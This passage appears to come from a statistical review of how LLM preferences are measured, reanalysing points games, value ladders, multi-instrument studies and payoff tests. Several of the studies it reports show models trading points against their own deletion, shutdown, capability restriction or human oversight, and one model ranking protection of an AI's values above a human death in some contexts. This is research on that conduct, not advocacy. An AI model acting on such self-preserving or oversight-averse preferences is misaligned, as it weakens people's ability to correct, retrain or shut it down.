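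The same approach can test whether acceptance has dropped below one half. Symmetric noise that grows with the stakes can't explain a drop that large. *Testing Order Constraints* (2014) gives the calculation for a single rate with a fixed limit. With a uniform prior and three acceptances in five, the probability that the true rate at $10,000 exceeds one half is 66%. So even if the dip were real, we couldn't tell from these data whether growing noise could have produced it.

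### Rechecking the points game

Mikaelson and colleagues required exact monotonicity, so chance could decide whether one of their 48 curves counted as orderly or unstable. The calculations below are this report's own and use the study's published summary figures.

The only adaptive curve is Gemini 2.5 Pro's under the threat of restricted capabilities, with a slope of −0.72 and a switch point of 5.15. On the fitted curve, the model chooses the full points 98% of the time at rank 0, 53% at rank 5 and 3% at rank 10. A perfectly stable model with exactly these probabilities, called 50 times at each of the eleven ranks, would have about a 3% chance of a reversal between two neighbouring ranks in the steep middle of the curve, and a 16% to 17% chance at either end, where the curve flattens out. Experiments would contain 0.9 reversals on average, and about 65% would contain at least one.

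So this stable model would fail the test of exact monotonicity about two times in three. Gemini's curve passed, but a very similar curve from GPT-4o under the same threat failed.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.72 | −0.73 |
| Switch point | 5.15 | 6.30 |
| Range | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Effect size *d* | 3.83 | 3.43 |
| Transition | Gradual | Unstable |
| Tier | Adaptive | Weak |

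The labels differ because one curve moved in the wrong direction somewhere and the other didn't. Chance alone would often produce that contrast, so it is hard to see a difference in coherence here.

Some labels changed when Mikaelson and colleagues reran the experiment with ten calls at each rank instead of 50 and told the models that the game was in its final round. Gemini's slope for restricted capabilities was −0.73, almost the same as before, but its curve was now "unstable". The smaller sample alone raises the chance of a reversal in the steepest part of the original curve from about 3% to about 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve for the same threat changed from "unstable" to a clean binary switch. Fewer calls can also have that effect, because they can miss rare answers. An answer that a model gives 2% of the time will appear at least once in 64% of sets of 50 calls but in only 18% of sets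 of ten. Either change could also be due to the new sentence about the final round.

Some of the unstable curves may be flat. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates under the threat of human oversight differed by 18 percentage points between the highest and the lowest rank. Its fitted curve is close to a constant 13%, and if the true rate were 13% throughout, the highest and lowest of eleven 50-call samples would still differ by about 15 points on average. The 18-point difference isn't evidence of erratic preferences or of a trade-off.

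Chance can't explain everything, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve for reduced GPU power has a range of 1.00, an effect size of 0.9129, a slope of −1.16 and a switch point of 1.42. That effect size is what results if the model always chose 3 at exactly two of the ranks from 0 to 5 and never chose it anywhere else. If those two were ranks 0 and 1, the curve would be a clean step, and the study would have called it a binary switch. The slope and switch point instead match ranks 0 and 2:

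| Stated reduction in GPU power | Choices of option 3, reconstructed |
|---|---|
| Rank 0 (none) | 50 of 50 |
| Rank 1 | 0 of 50 |
| Rank 2 | 50 of 50 |
| Ranks 3 to 10 | 0 of 50 at each |

On this reconstruction, the model turned down the points every time for the mildest reduction and took them every time for a slightly worse one. If the true rates at ranks 1 and 2 were equal, a perfect split in the wrong direction would have a chance of about 1 in 10²⁹. The rate at which the model takes the points crosses one half three times, so the switch point of 1.42 is not a useful threshold.

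The pattern also seems to have recurred in the final-round run, which would not happen if it were an accident of token sampling. The effect size for reduced GPU power was again 0.9129, and the slope of −1.09 and switch point of 1.40 match the same two ranks with ten calls each. Both matches assume that the regression penalised steep slopes slightly, which would also explain why the study reports finite slopes for perfect steps.

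The cause of the reversal is less clear. The prompts at ranks 1 and 2 differ by a single digit, and the options are also named 1, 2 and 3, so the stated rank may have influenced which option the model chose. If so, the reversal is real but unrelated to computing power. Labeling the options with letters instead of numbers would test this.

A monotonicity test with a suitable bootstrap would separate curves like this one from those that are only noisy. The test would still need a correction for the number of curves, because at a 5% cut-off, 48 perfectly stable curves would produce up to two or three false alarms on average.

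### Rechecking the value ladders

The strict test that Ajavi and colleagues applied to their value ladders has the same weakness. In their example, a curve fails because the model chose one tier 48% of the time and the tier below it 50% of the time.

Flat curves can also pass the test. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves passed the strict test but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% were monotonic without a detectable trend.

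The comparison is hardest on the base version of GLM-4.5, which scored only 10.1%. The other models' scores come from counts of answers, which often tie between neighbouring tiers at temperature 0, and ties pass the strict test. The base model's scores come from the probabilities it gave each answer, which vary continuously and almost never tie, so even a drop from 0.4312 to 0.4311 fails. Seven zeros always pass, but seven different numbers in random order pass only if they rise at every step, which has a 1 in 5,040 chance. Rounding the base model's probabilities to the answer it would have given at temperature 0 would make the comparison fairer.

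Many small dips in rising curves would explain the base model's low score better than the strong trend in the wrong direction that Ajavi and colleagues suggest. Such a trend is unlikely because their Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which detects only rises, found a significant one in 87.4% of the base model's curves.

They anticipated the objection that the strict test is too harsh, and added three other measures. The first is an *R*² for the isotonic fit, which is the share of a curve's variation that the closest monotonic curve can reproduce. It averages 0.93, which shows that most curves are close to monotonic in shape, but a curve can have a high *R*² and still contain a large fall. If a model chose the ladder outcome at rates of 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 1 and 1 across the seven tiers, the *R*² would be 0.92 despite the drop from 0.5 to 0. The measure also takes the better of a rising fit and a falling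 one, so a model that consistently preferred the worse tiers would get a perfect score.

The trend test shows that the tiers affect the models' choices, but it can't detect a local fall, as in the example with $10,000. It also overstates the significance of the trends because it counts repeats at temperature 0 as independent answers.

The third measure, held-out prediction, is the best evidence in the study that the response to the tiers is systematic. But the logistic model used for the predictions has a single slope for the tier, so it can't represent a dip, and its predictions would be just as accurate for a language model that preferred the worse tiers. None of the three measures shows whether a given reversal is too large to be due to chance.

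Two other measures in the study's appendix come closer. One counts pairs of neighbouring tiers whose confidence intervals don't overlap and whose rates are in the wrong order, but the published results don't include those counts. The other is a bootstrap that resamples each curve 2,000 times and treats a reversal as genuine if fewer than half of the resampled curves are monotonic. However, it resamples from the observed rates, including the dip, rather than from a monotonic fit. In the invented offer data, the rate at $1,000 is 100%, so a resampled curve can be monotonic only if all five resampled answers at $10,000 are acceptances. The probability of that is 0.6⁵, or 8%, so this bootstrap would classify the dip as genuine, although a monotonic curve produces a departure that large about one time in five. Chawla and colleagues avoided this mistake in their transitivity test by simulating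 from a fitted curve that satisfied the rule they were testing.

Token sampling can't explain the reversals in models that answered without reasoning, but persistent, accidental effects of wording might. To see how large those effects would have to be, suppose a model values each tier exactly one unit more than the tier below, values the fixed statement the same as the middle tier, and answers consistently in both presentation orders. Suppose also that the wording of each tier adds a random error to its value. If the error has a standard deviation of one unit, 20% of the curves will contain a reversal. If it is two units, 55% will. The observed failure rate of 40.5% lies between the two, so a model with perfectly ordered underlying values could produce it. Reversals are less common when the fixed statement's value is far from the middle of the ladder, so the errors would have to be larger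 in those cases.

Ajavi and colleagues could check this explanation with their existing data. An unlucky phrase in one tier should lower that tier's rate against many of the 30 fixed statements, so the reversals within a ladder should cluster at the same step. If they appear at different steps for different statements, the wording of the tiers alone can't explain them. A reversal would be hardest to dismiss if the rate dropped from well above one half to well below it, and did so again when the tiers were rewritten.

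## Whether the threshold survives a change of question

A reversal that is too large to be chance may still depend on the wording of the prompts that produced it. More calls with the same prompts can't show whether it would also appear if they were paraphrased, so a researcher has to ask the question in a second way. If the average answers to the two versions disagree and extra calls don't remove the disagreement, it is a persistent discrepancy.

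### Ten wordings of one offer

Suppose a researcher writes ten wordings of the same $100 offer, makes 20 calls with each, and finds that the model accepts half the time overall. If every wording had a true acceptance rate of 0.5, the ten observed rates would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11.

If the observed standard deviation is 0.30, chance explains little of it. Variances add, so the true spread between wordings is about √(0.30² − 0.11²) = 0.28. Making ten times as many calls with each wording would cut the part due to chance from 0.11 to 0.035, but the observed spread would still be slightly above 0.28.

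The beta-binomial model describes this kind of variation. Each wording gets its own acceptance probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with parameters *α* and *β*). The answers to that wording are then independent draws with that probability. If *μ* is the average probability, the rate observed in *n* calls has variance

*μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n* · (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1/(*α* + *β* + 1).

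Here *ρ* is the correlation between two answers to the same wording. In the example, the model gives *ρ* = 0.33 and a true spread of 0.29, slightly more than simple subtraction gives. Both *α* and *β* are close to 1, so the distribution is almost flat. Some wordings would nearly always get an acceptance and others nearly always a refusal, but the overall rate of 50% would not show this variation.

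A spread of that size can shift the threshold considerably. If the acceptance curve is as steep as it is between $10 and $100 in the first section's invented example, a wording with a 50% acceptance rate at $100 has its threshold at $100, while one with a 78% rate at $100 has its threshold at about $35.

The model also implies that 200 calls give a more precise estimate when they are spread over more wordings. The standard error of the average acceptance rate across possible wordings is 0.09 with ten wordings and 20 calls each, but 0.04 with 100 wordings and two calls each.

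Real models can be very sensitive to such changes. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of measuring a model's values: the probability of an answer token, the probability of a whole sentence, and generated text. All three gave widely varying results when the researchers changed prompts and option formats without changing their meaning.

### Five instruments and fifteen outcomes

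Rewording a question keeps its form, such as a yes-or-no offer, so changing the instrument itself is a stricter test. Published experiments disagree about how coherent model preferences are, but they used different instruments, models and outcomes, so it is hard to tell which of these differences explains the disagreement. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) held the models and outcomes fixed and varied the instrument.

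The study covered 15 outcomes relevant to model welfare, including shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. Hung put them to eight models at temperature 1, with five replicates for each of five instruments:

- a forced choice between two outcomes, worded as in Mazeika and colleagues' study
- a points game with numbered levels of harm or reward, as in Mikaelson and colleagues' study
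- a similar ramp with verbal levels, based on Keeling and colleagues' study
- a direct request for the rate at which one outcome trades against another
- a request to predict which of two outcomes the model is about to choose

For the two ramps, Hung estimated the switch point by the Spearman–Kärber method. It treats the rise in acceptance between two neighbouring offers as the share of thresholds lying between them, places that share at the midpoint, and takes the average:

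threshold = Σ*ᵢ* (*pᵢ₊₁* − *pᵢ*)(*xᵢ* + *xᵢ₊₁*)/2.

The method suits models that never switch, for which a logistic fit can't estimate a threshold. But it can hide a reversal, because when the offers are equally spaced, the result depends only on the sum of the acceptance rates and not on which offers the model refused. With offers on a logarithmic scale, the method gives a threshold of $79 for the first section's invented data, and it would give $32 without the dip at $10,000. The dip therefore raises the estimated threshold, although the curve crosses one half at the same offer in both cases.

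The five instruments produce scores in different units, so Hung standardised the scores for each combination of model and instrument. This removes overall differences between models and between instruments, leaving only how each model orders and spaces the 15 outcomes. The study therefore tests whether a ranking holds when the instrument changes. A threshold in dollars or points could move even if the ranking stayed the same.

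Hung analysed the scores using generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The method estimates how much each choice about how to measure, such as which instrument to use, contributes to the variation in scores. The shares of variation for the standardised scores were as follows.

| Source of variation | Share | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% | A ranking common to all models and instruments |
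| Model by outcome | 2.7% | What is distinctive about a model's ranking on every instrument |
| Instrument by outcome | 29.7% | A ranking that an instrument tends to produce in every model |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 18.6% | What is distinctive about a model's ranking on one instrument |
| Residual | 31.1% | Differences between replicates |

Hung's main figure is that 87.6% of the variation distinguishing one model from another changed with the instrument (the three-way term divided by the sum of the three-way and model-by-outcome terms). Noisy data would push this figure above zero even if the instruments agreed perfectly, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model had one ranking that determined its answers on every instrument. The simulated figure averaged 27.8%, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%, so noise alone is not a plausible explanation for 87.6%.

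The same variances predict how well a new set of measurements would reproduce a model's distinctive ranking. With *nᵢ* instruments and *nᵣ* replicates, the generalisability coefficient is

*G* = *σ*²(model by outcome) / [*σ*²(model by outcome) + *σ*²(three-way)/*nᵢ* + *σ*²(residual)/(*nᵢnᵣ*)].

More replicates shrink only the last term, while more instruments shrink the last two.

| Instruments | Replicates | Coefficient |
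|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.516 |

Doubling the replicates requires as many calls as doubling the instruments but raises the coefficient far less. With five instruments, even unlimited replicates would raise it only to about 0.42. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

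Other researchers have applied the theory to language models for similar reasons. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses it to work out whether an audit of brand recommendations needs more repeats, more models or both. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) finds that the ranking of models on a measure taken from their internal activations changes with the prompt. Averaging over prompts can fix such a comparison, but adding test items can't.

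### What the 87.6% leaves out

The 87.6% figure ignores the outcome term, which is where a perfectly stable ranking would appear if all the models shared it. The figure can therefore easily make a model's ranking seem almost entirely a product of the instrument. When the question is whether a single model's whole ranking survives a change of instrument, the outcome term should count as part of the preference and the instrument-by-outcome term as part of the instrument's effect. The instrument's share is then about 70%, so the instrument still matters more than the model's stable ranking, but by a smaller margin. The coefficient for five instruments and five replicates rises from 0.35 to 0.65, and the one for a single measurement rises from 0.05 to 0.21.

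The result also covers only five of the eight models. The analysis needed a score in every cell, so Hung excluded Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 70B. Hermes often hit the response-length limit. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score, which left no ranking to analyse. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered zero 96% of the time on the same instrument but stayed in the analysis, where standardising would have inflated the small variation from its few other answers. This inflation probably doesn't explain the main result, because removing any one instrument left the figure between 81% and 93%, and removing any one model left it between 78% and 93%.

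Instruments of the same type agreed closely. Averaged over all eight models, the rankings from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two ramps at 0.86. The correlations between forced choice and the ramps were 0.01 for numbered levels and −0.29 for verbal ones. The five instruments therefore amounted to closer to three distinct measures, and adding a close copy of an existing one would help less than the formula predicts.

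Hung had oriented every score so that higher meant more willing to accept the outcome, and so expected all ten correlations to be positive. Two were negative. Both involved the verbal ramp, for which Hung had to write the wording for favourable outcomes, so a sign error is possible. An error that reversed the whole ramp is unlikely, because correcting it would turn the 0.86 agreement with the numbered ramp into −0.86. An error affecting only the favourable outcomes is harder to rule out. Neither error would explain the near-zero correlation between forced choice and the numbered ramp.

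The results held up much better for some outcomes than for others. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the coefficient for differences between models was 0.894 for human oversight but zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing interaction and memory between conversations. The models may all have valued these last four outcomes similarly, so a zero doesn't show that they were indifferent to them.

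Each instrument also had only one set of wordings, so some of what Hung attributes to the instrument may come from its particular phrasing. Testing more paraphrases of the same instrument would average out the effects of phrasing.

### Prices that should add up

Hung had to standardise scores because the instruments used different units. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* avoids this problem by asking two kinds of question that are both answered in dollars. One asks for the most a described user would pay for a single item. The other lists prices for two items and asks how much the second item's price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

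The model's answers to different questions about the same offers should be consistent. Suppose its answers imply that a user would pay up to $400 for flight A, listed at $350, and up to $300 for flight B, listed at $280. Flight A leaves the user $50 better off and flight B only $20, so B would have to become $30 cheaper to match A. If the model instead answers that B must become $60 cheaper, the two results differ by $30, but A is preferred in both. If it answers that B could cost $10 more and still match A, the preferred flight has changed from A to B.

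The researchers tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, with three user descriptions for each. They made 15 fresh calls for each of 300 questions, or 4,500 calls per model. For every combination of model, type of item and user, they gave each item whatever dollar value best fitted all the answers. An answer to question *c* in call *i* then has three parts:

*Yᵢ*(*c*) = *m*(*c*) + *δ*(*c*) + *εᵢ*(*c*).

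Here *m*(*c*) is the answer implied by the best-fitting values, *δ*(*c*) is the persistent discrepancy, and *εᵢ*(*c*) is the noise in one call. If single answers have variance *σ*², and the researchers fit *r* values to *Q* questions with *n* calls each, the expected average squared misfit is

((*Q* − *r*)/*Q*) · *σ*²/*n* + (1/*Q*) Σ *δ*(*c*)².

Only the first term shrinks as *n* grows. The flight tests fit 19 values to 38 questions. If single answers had a standard deviation of $20, noise alone would produce a misfit of about $3.70 with 15 calls per question and $0.37 with 1,500. The actual flight misfits averaged between $7.70 and $18.40, depending on the model.

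To test whether noise could explain the misfit, the researchers ran a bootstrap on the assumption that the fitted values are correct. They resampled the variation around each question's average, added it to the answer implied by the fit, and fitted the values again. This avoids the mistake in Ajavi and colleagues' bootstrap.

After a correction for multiple tests, five of the six models failed all nine tests. Qwen 3.6 27B failed only four, though it was no more consistent than the others. It had the largest average misfit on flights and hotels, but its answers apparently varied so much between calls that the test often couldn't separate persistent discrepancies from noise.

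The misfit was 1.6% to 6.1% of typical prices for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The researchers caution against comparing them directly, because the hotel test had a different structure, with only three items.

When the researchers compared the two kinds of question, they found significant disagreement in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but the preferred offer clearly changed in only 2% to 12.5%. Across all six models, 211 of 288 comparisons showed significant disagreement, and 19 showed a clear change in the preferred offer. The models were therefore much more consistent about which offer they favoured than about how much they favoured it. The disagreement is still a problem for measuring a threshold, where small differences in value matter.

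The tests also assume that an item's value doesn't depend on its price, so that each extra dollar makes an offer worse by the same amount. If a user has a tight budget, the last $100 of rent may matter more than the first, and stable preferences could fail the test. The questions also concern a described user's preferences, so a failure shows inconsistent judgements about someone else's preferences.

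### Choosing, pricing and voting

An experiment of 25,920 calls found a similar conflict in models' choices between gambles. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, saw 28 pairs of bets like those in Lichtenstein and Slovic's casino experiment, each with one safer bet and one with a bigger prize. In fresh calls, the models chose which bet they preferred and, separately, gave a selling price for each, with ten calls per question.

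Let *c* be the share of calls in which a model chooses the safer bet, and *v* the probability that it prices the safer bet higher, with ties split evenly. If one choice and one pair of prices are picked at random, they disagree with probability

*c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*.

This rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. On its own, it provides little evidence about stability, because a model with no preference between the bets would give conflicting answers half the time. A more useful figure is |*c* − *v*|, the lowest rate of disagreement consistent with those two shares, however the choices and prices were paired. If a model chose the safer bet 80% of the time but priced it higher only 35% of the time, the simple rate would be 59%, but its choices and prices would have to disagree at least 45% of the time.

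This lower bound averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. In most disagreements, the model chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, a pattern also seen in people. These cases made up 38.9 of the 48.4 percentage points of disagreement with little reasoning, and 25.4 of the 30.7 with more. Pure indifference would produce this pattern and its reverse equally often.

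Sampling noise inflates the bound somewhat. If *c* and *v* were both truly one half, ten calls per question would give an average bound of about 16% by chance. The inflation is smaller when the answers are more one-sided, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole result. The true bound is still probably lower than reported.

The closest comparison to an offer sequence comes from environmental economics, where researchers survey people about goods that have no market price. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at a stated annual tax. They tested ten tax amounts from $20 to $3,000, with ten calls at each amount. They separately asked four of the models for the highest tax the household should accept.

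Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 calls of the first round, including those with a $3,000 tax and a household income of $75,000. But when asked for a maximum at an income of $100,000, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, depending on the improvement. GPT-4o mini voted yes to $3,000 in 87% of calls and gave median maximums between $400 and $1,200. A researcher using only the votes would conclude that these models had no threshold in the tested range, even though the open question yields a threshold well inside it.

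A habit of answering yes could explain the flat votes, and Alexander and Kling had not yet tested whether swapping the order of the options changed the votes. Answers to the open question weren't stable either. Letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

Newer models did better on the votes. Claude Sonnet 5 never voted for the $3,000 tax in the comparable scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Terra voted for it in 8% of calls. Their support fell clearly as the tax rose, and most of the small reversals in the study's vote curves were within sampling noise. But Alexander and Kling asked only the four older models the open question, so it is unknown whether the newer models' thresholds would hold in that format.

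### Ratings, free answers and the surrounding task

Preferences can also be measured without asking for prices or choices. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 35 configurations on 5,144 situations. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own responses.

Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices to compare. All 17 tended to choose the responses they had earlier rated higher, and ten passed all the researchers' checks for statistical significance and consistency across four sets of situations. The typical configuration chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Ratings therefore predict choices fairly well, but many choices still differ from those a stable ranking would have produced.

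GLM-4.7, for example, rated a response about support and financial advice highest for one situation, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons. The model's own answer focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

Chetvergov and colleagues also summarised each kind of answer as a ranking of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between choices and free answers. The correlations involving free answers may be lower partly because software inferred the values from the text, and different scoring programs often disagreed about the same answer. Option order also affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test this, although the effect was typically small.

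The study ran each question once at temperature 0, so some of the conflicts between ratings and choices may be near-ties rather than firm contradictions.

Trhlik and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the task around it. Their experiment on exchange rates used 50 outcomes, five surrounding tasks and 122,500 answers per model. The broad ranking was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, for two when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

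The median factor of 2.47 for changes in exchange rates compares the highest and lowest of five contexts. The typical difference between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55, which would move a $100 threshold to about $155 or $65. Some of this variation is sampling noise, since the highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if context has no effect. Exchange rates can become extreme when the outcome in the denominator has a value close to zero, which makes the very large shifts in a few pairs hard to interpret. When Trhlik and colleagues used $1 million or $100 million as the denominator, the exchange rate for human lives still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

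When Llama 3.3 70B chose between countries, context had a significant effect in 37% of tests, paraphrasing in 10% and temperature in 5%. Since each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, the temperature result is what chance would produce, and the paraphrasing result (3 of 30 tests) is not clearly higher. Asking without a surrounding task doesn't avoid the effect of context, because the answers given without a task were not an average of the answers given with one.

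### Whether the instruments measure the same thing

Defenders of stable preferences can reply that these instruments measure different things. A bathroom scale and a tape measure rank people differently, but neither is unreliable. Similarly, a points game measures how much harm it takes to outweigh a few points, while a forced choice compares two outcomes without points. A model could answer each consistently even if the two results differ.

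This reply fits Hung's results well, because the ramps agreed with each other and so did the two pairwise-choice instruments. It also fits some context effects, since a school essay and a video script may call for different judgements. If the reply is right, disagreement between instruments is no reason to think a reversal within one offer sequence comes from an unstable preference. The model may have a regular acceptance curve for yes-or-no offers even if its stated prices follow another pattern.

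The reply is much less convincing when two questions ask for the same quantity in the same units. The highest tax a household should accept is, by definition, the point above which it should vote no. If the value of money is constant, the difference between the maximum prices for two items should equal the compensation for swapping them. In these cases, a defender has to explain why the answers differ.

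The threshold could change with the question because some questions get noisier answers than others. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices and stated prices can give different results even if a person has one fixed preference. Suppose someone slightly prefers a sure payment to a lottery. If their choices are noisy and their prices precise, they might choose the payment 60% of the time but price the lottery below it 95% of the time.

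But symmetric noise can't push a probability past one half, so the two probabilities must fall on the same side of it. Most economic experiments can't check this for each person, because each person answers each question only a few times and researchers then average over people with different preferences. The check is easy with a language model because researchers can put each question to the same model many times.

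So for the gambles, even a large lower bound on disagreement is compatible with a single preference, unless *c* and *v* fall on opposite sides of one half. The average bounds of 34.2% and 27.1% don't show how often that happened. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers about the tax fail the check. It voted for a $3,000 tax every time, but its median stated maximum was far below $3,000, so fewer than half of its answers could have supported the tax. No single threshold with symmetric noise fits both results. A strong tendency to say yes could still reconcile them, because that noise would not be symmetric.

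The evidence from people is similarly divided. O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 published experiments on risky choices and found that about 80% were statistically compatible with stable preferences, even under their strictest assumptions about noise. But they could run a more powerful test on a second dataset, which included both choices and prices from the same people. Assuming normally distributed preferences and noise, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. A study that compares only two overall percentages can therefore miss instability that would be detectable if each person's answers were linked.

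For language models, the reply also depends on whether each instrument gives the same threshold under many wordings, which most of these studies did not test. If the thresholds from yes-or-no offers cluster around $100 and those from requests for a price cluster around $30, it is reasonable to think that the model responds consistently to two different questions. But if each instrument's own thresholds range from $10 to $1,000, saying that the instruments measure different things explains very little. Even in the first case, a developer planning to offer a model a deal would need the threshold from the instrument that most resembles the deal.

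## Whether the threshold moves when the payoffs change

A threshold should stay put when only the wording changes, but it should move when the payoffs do. Suppose a model refuses every offer below $100 because $100 is the usual price for such tasks in its training data. Its acceptance curve could be steep and recur in fresh calls and paraphrases, although the model would be repeating a convention rather than weighing what it gains by accepting. A researcher can check this by paying for refusals. If refusing brings a sum *r*, a model that compares outcomes accepts when

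*v*(*x*) − *c* > *v*(*r*),

so its threshold must rise with *r*. A remembered price would stay where it was.

Consistency and responsiveness are separate requirements. A model that repeats a remembered price is consistent but unresponsive, while a model with noisy answers can still be responsive if its whole curve shifts when *r* changes.

### Paying the model to refuse

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* ran this test in an ultimatum game over 100 points. Twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, received offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each offer. Refusing an offer paid the model nothing in the ordinary version and a guaranteed 40 points in the second version.

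A model that only maximizes points should accept every offer in the ordinary version. In the second version, it should refuse offers up to 37 and accept 45 and 50, while an offer of 40 earns the same points either way. People usually refuse offers below about a third of the total, so the informative offers are those between 30 and 40. Below that range, both human convention and the payoffs favour refusing, and above it both favour accepting. A fixed schedule of offers was necessary because the models originally bargained with copies of themselves, and seven of the nine never received an offer in that range.

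A model that dislikes unfair splits should have a different threshold, but that threshold should still rise when refusing earns more. Suppose a model loses half a point of value for every point by which the other player is ahead. An offer of 25 leaves it 50 points behind, so the offer is worth nothing to it, and its threshold in the ordinary version is 25. When refusing earns it 40 points, the threshold rises to 45, because 45 minus half of the 10-point gap is 40.

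R1-Distill, the only model in the study trained to reason, refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. The table shows six of the other models and their thresholds, meaning the highest offer each one refused. The last column shows how much of the maximum 375 each would earn from one pass through the nine offers in the second version if it always followed its threshold.

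| Model | Threshold, refusing pays 0 | Threshold, refusing pays 40 | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 | 375 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 | 372 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 | 370 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 | 365 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 | 320 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | None | 290 |

Phi-3 and Llama-3.1 refused too rarely and too irregularly to have a threshold in the second version, and the other three models' thresholds did not move.

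According to the study, only R1-Distill's threshold moved to where the payoffs required, and Qwen2.5-7B's moved part of the way. But when refusing pays 40, accepting an offer of 40 pays the same as refusing it, so Qwen2.5-7B's threshold also seems to be in the right place, even if its answers were less regular. The threshold therefore moved to the right place in one or two of the twelve models.

Qwen3-32B is the model whose human-like threshold the payoffs do not justify. It accepted 33 and 37 when refusing would have paid 40, losing 7 points and 3 points. The losses are small, but symmetric noise cannot explain them if the model usually accepted these offers. The study calls this the clearest case of a memorised boundary. But a remembered human threshold should also have appeared in the ordinary version, where the convention comes from, so memory alone doesn't explain the result either.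 The guaranteed payment apparently made the model start refusing, and the convention may have determined the offer at which it stopped refusing.

Total earnings are a poor substitute for measuring the threshold. A model that refused all nine offers would earn 360 points, only 15 below the maximum, even though its choices wouldn't depend on the offers. Qwen3-8B did the opposite and accepted every offer in both versions, including one of 10 points when refusing guaranteed 40.

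### Reasoning and changes of scale

These results may not apply to stronger models or to models that reason before answering. The Qwen3 models ran with their optional reasoning mode off, and the only evidence about reasoning comes from R1-Distill.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, in a game where a player earns more by matching an opponent's choice. Foster raised the prize for matching on one option from two to eight times a base amount, and varied the labels and order of the options so that neither could explain a shift. With reasoning, all six models moved towards the option with the larger prize. At the highest prize they chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% in an earlier experiment with people. Without reasoning, two of the three open-weight models barely changed their choices as the prize rose.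 When a model's choices don't change with the payoffs, the reason may therefore be that it had to answer immediately.

However, a player can respond to a payoff without choosing well. In the equilibrium of Foster's game, this player should choose each option half the time regardless of the prize, because the opponent avoids the choice that would let the player win it.

A threshold that moves when the payoffs change doesn't prove that the model cares about outcomes. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a game by the same factor, which changes only the units, yet cooperation rates in five commercial models shifted substantially. An offer experiment should therefore include both a change that ought to move the threshold, such as paying for refusals, and one that ought not to, such as stating every sum in cents.

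### The final round of the points game

Mikaelson and colleagues changed the payoffs in their points game less directly. Models might have avoided option 3 to protect future points, since a deleted model can't play again. To test this "instrumental" explanation, the researchers added the sentence "This is the FINAL round of the game" in a rerun with ten calls per rank. If this explanation is right, the switch points for deletion, shutdown and capability restriction should rise in a final round, because models should tolerate more of each. The switch point for human oversight should hardly move, because oversight doesn't threaten future points.

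Six of the original eight models were still available. The table shows the switch points before and after the change for three of them.

| | Capability restriction | Deletion | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| GPT-4o | 6.30 → 8.99 | 3.89 → 2.56 | 7.34 → 3.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.15 → 6.57 | 1.05 → 0.66 | 8.45 → 8.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.58 → 2.90 | 4.50 → 3.50 | 3.83 → 1.40 |

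Only GPT-4o's and Gemini's thresholds moved as predicted for capability restriction, and all three models became less tolerant of deletion. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that concern for future points cannot explain most of the behaviour.

Ten calls per rank are enough to detect some of these shifts. Sonnet 4.5 took the points in all 50 calls at a stated 40% chance of deletion. Its published switch point and effect size imply that it did so in none of ten calls in the final round. If the true rates were equal, the probability of such a complete split would be about 1 in 75 billion. GPT-4o's drop in tolerance for oversight is also far too large to be sampling noise.

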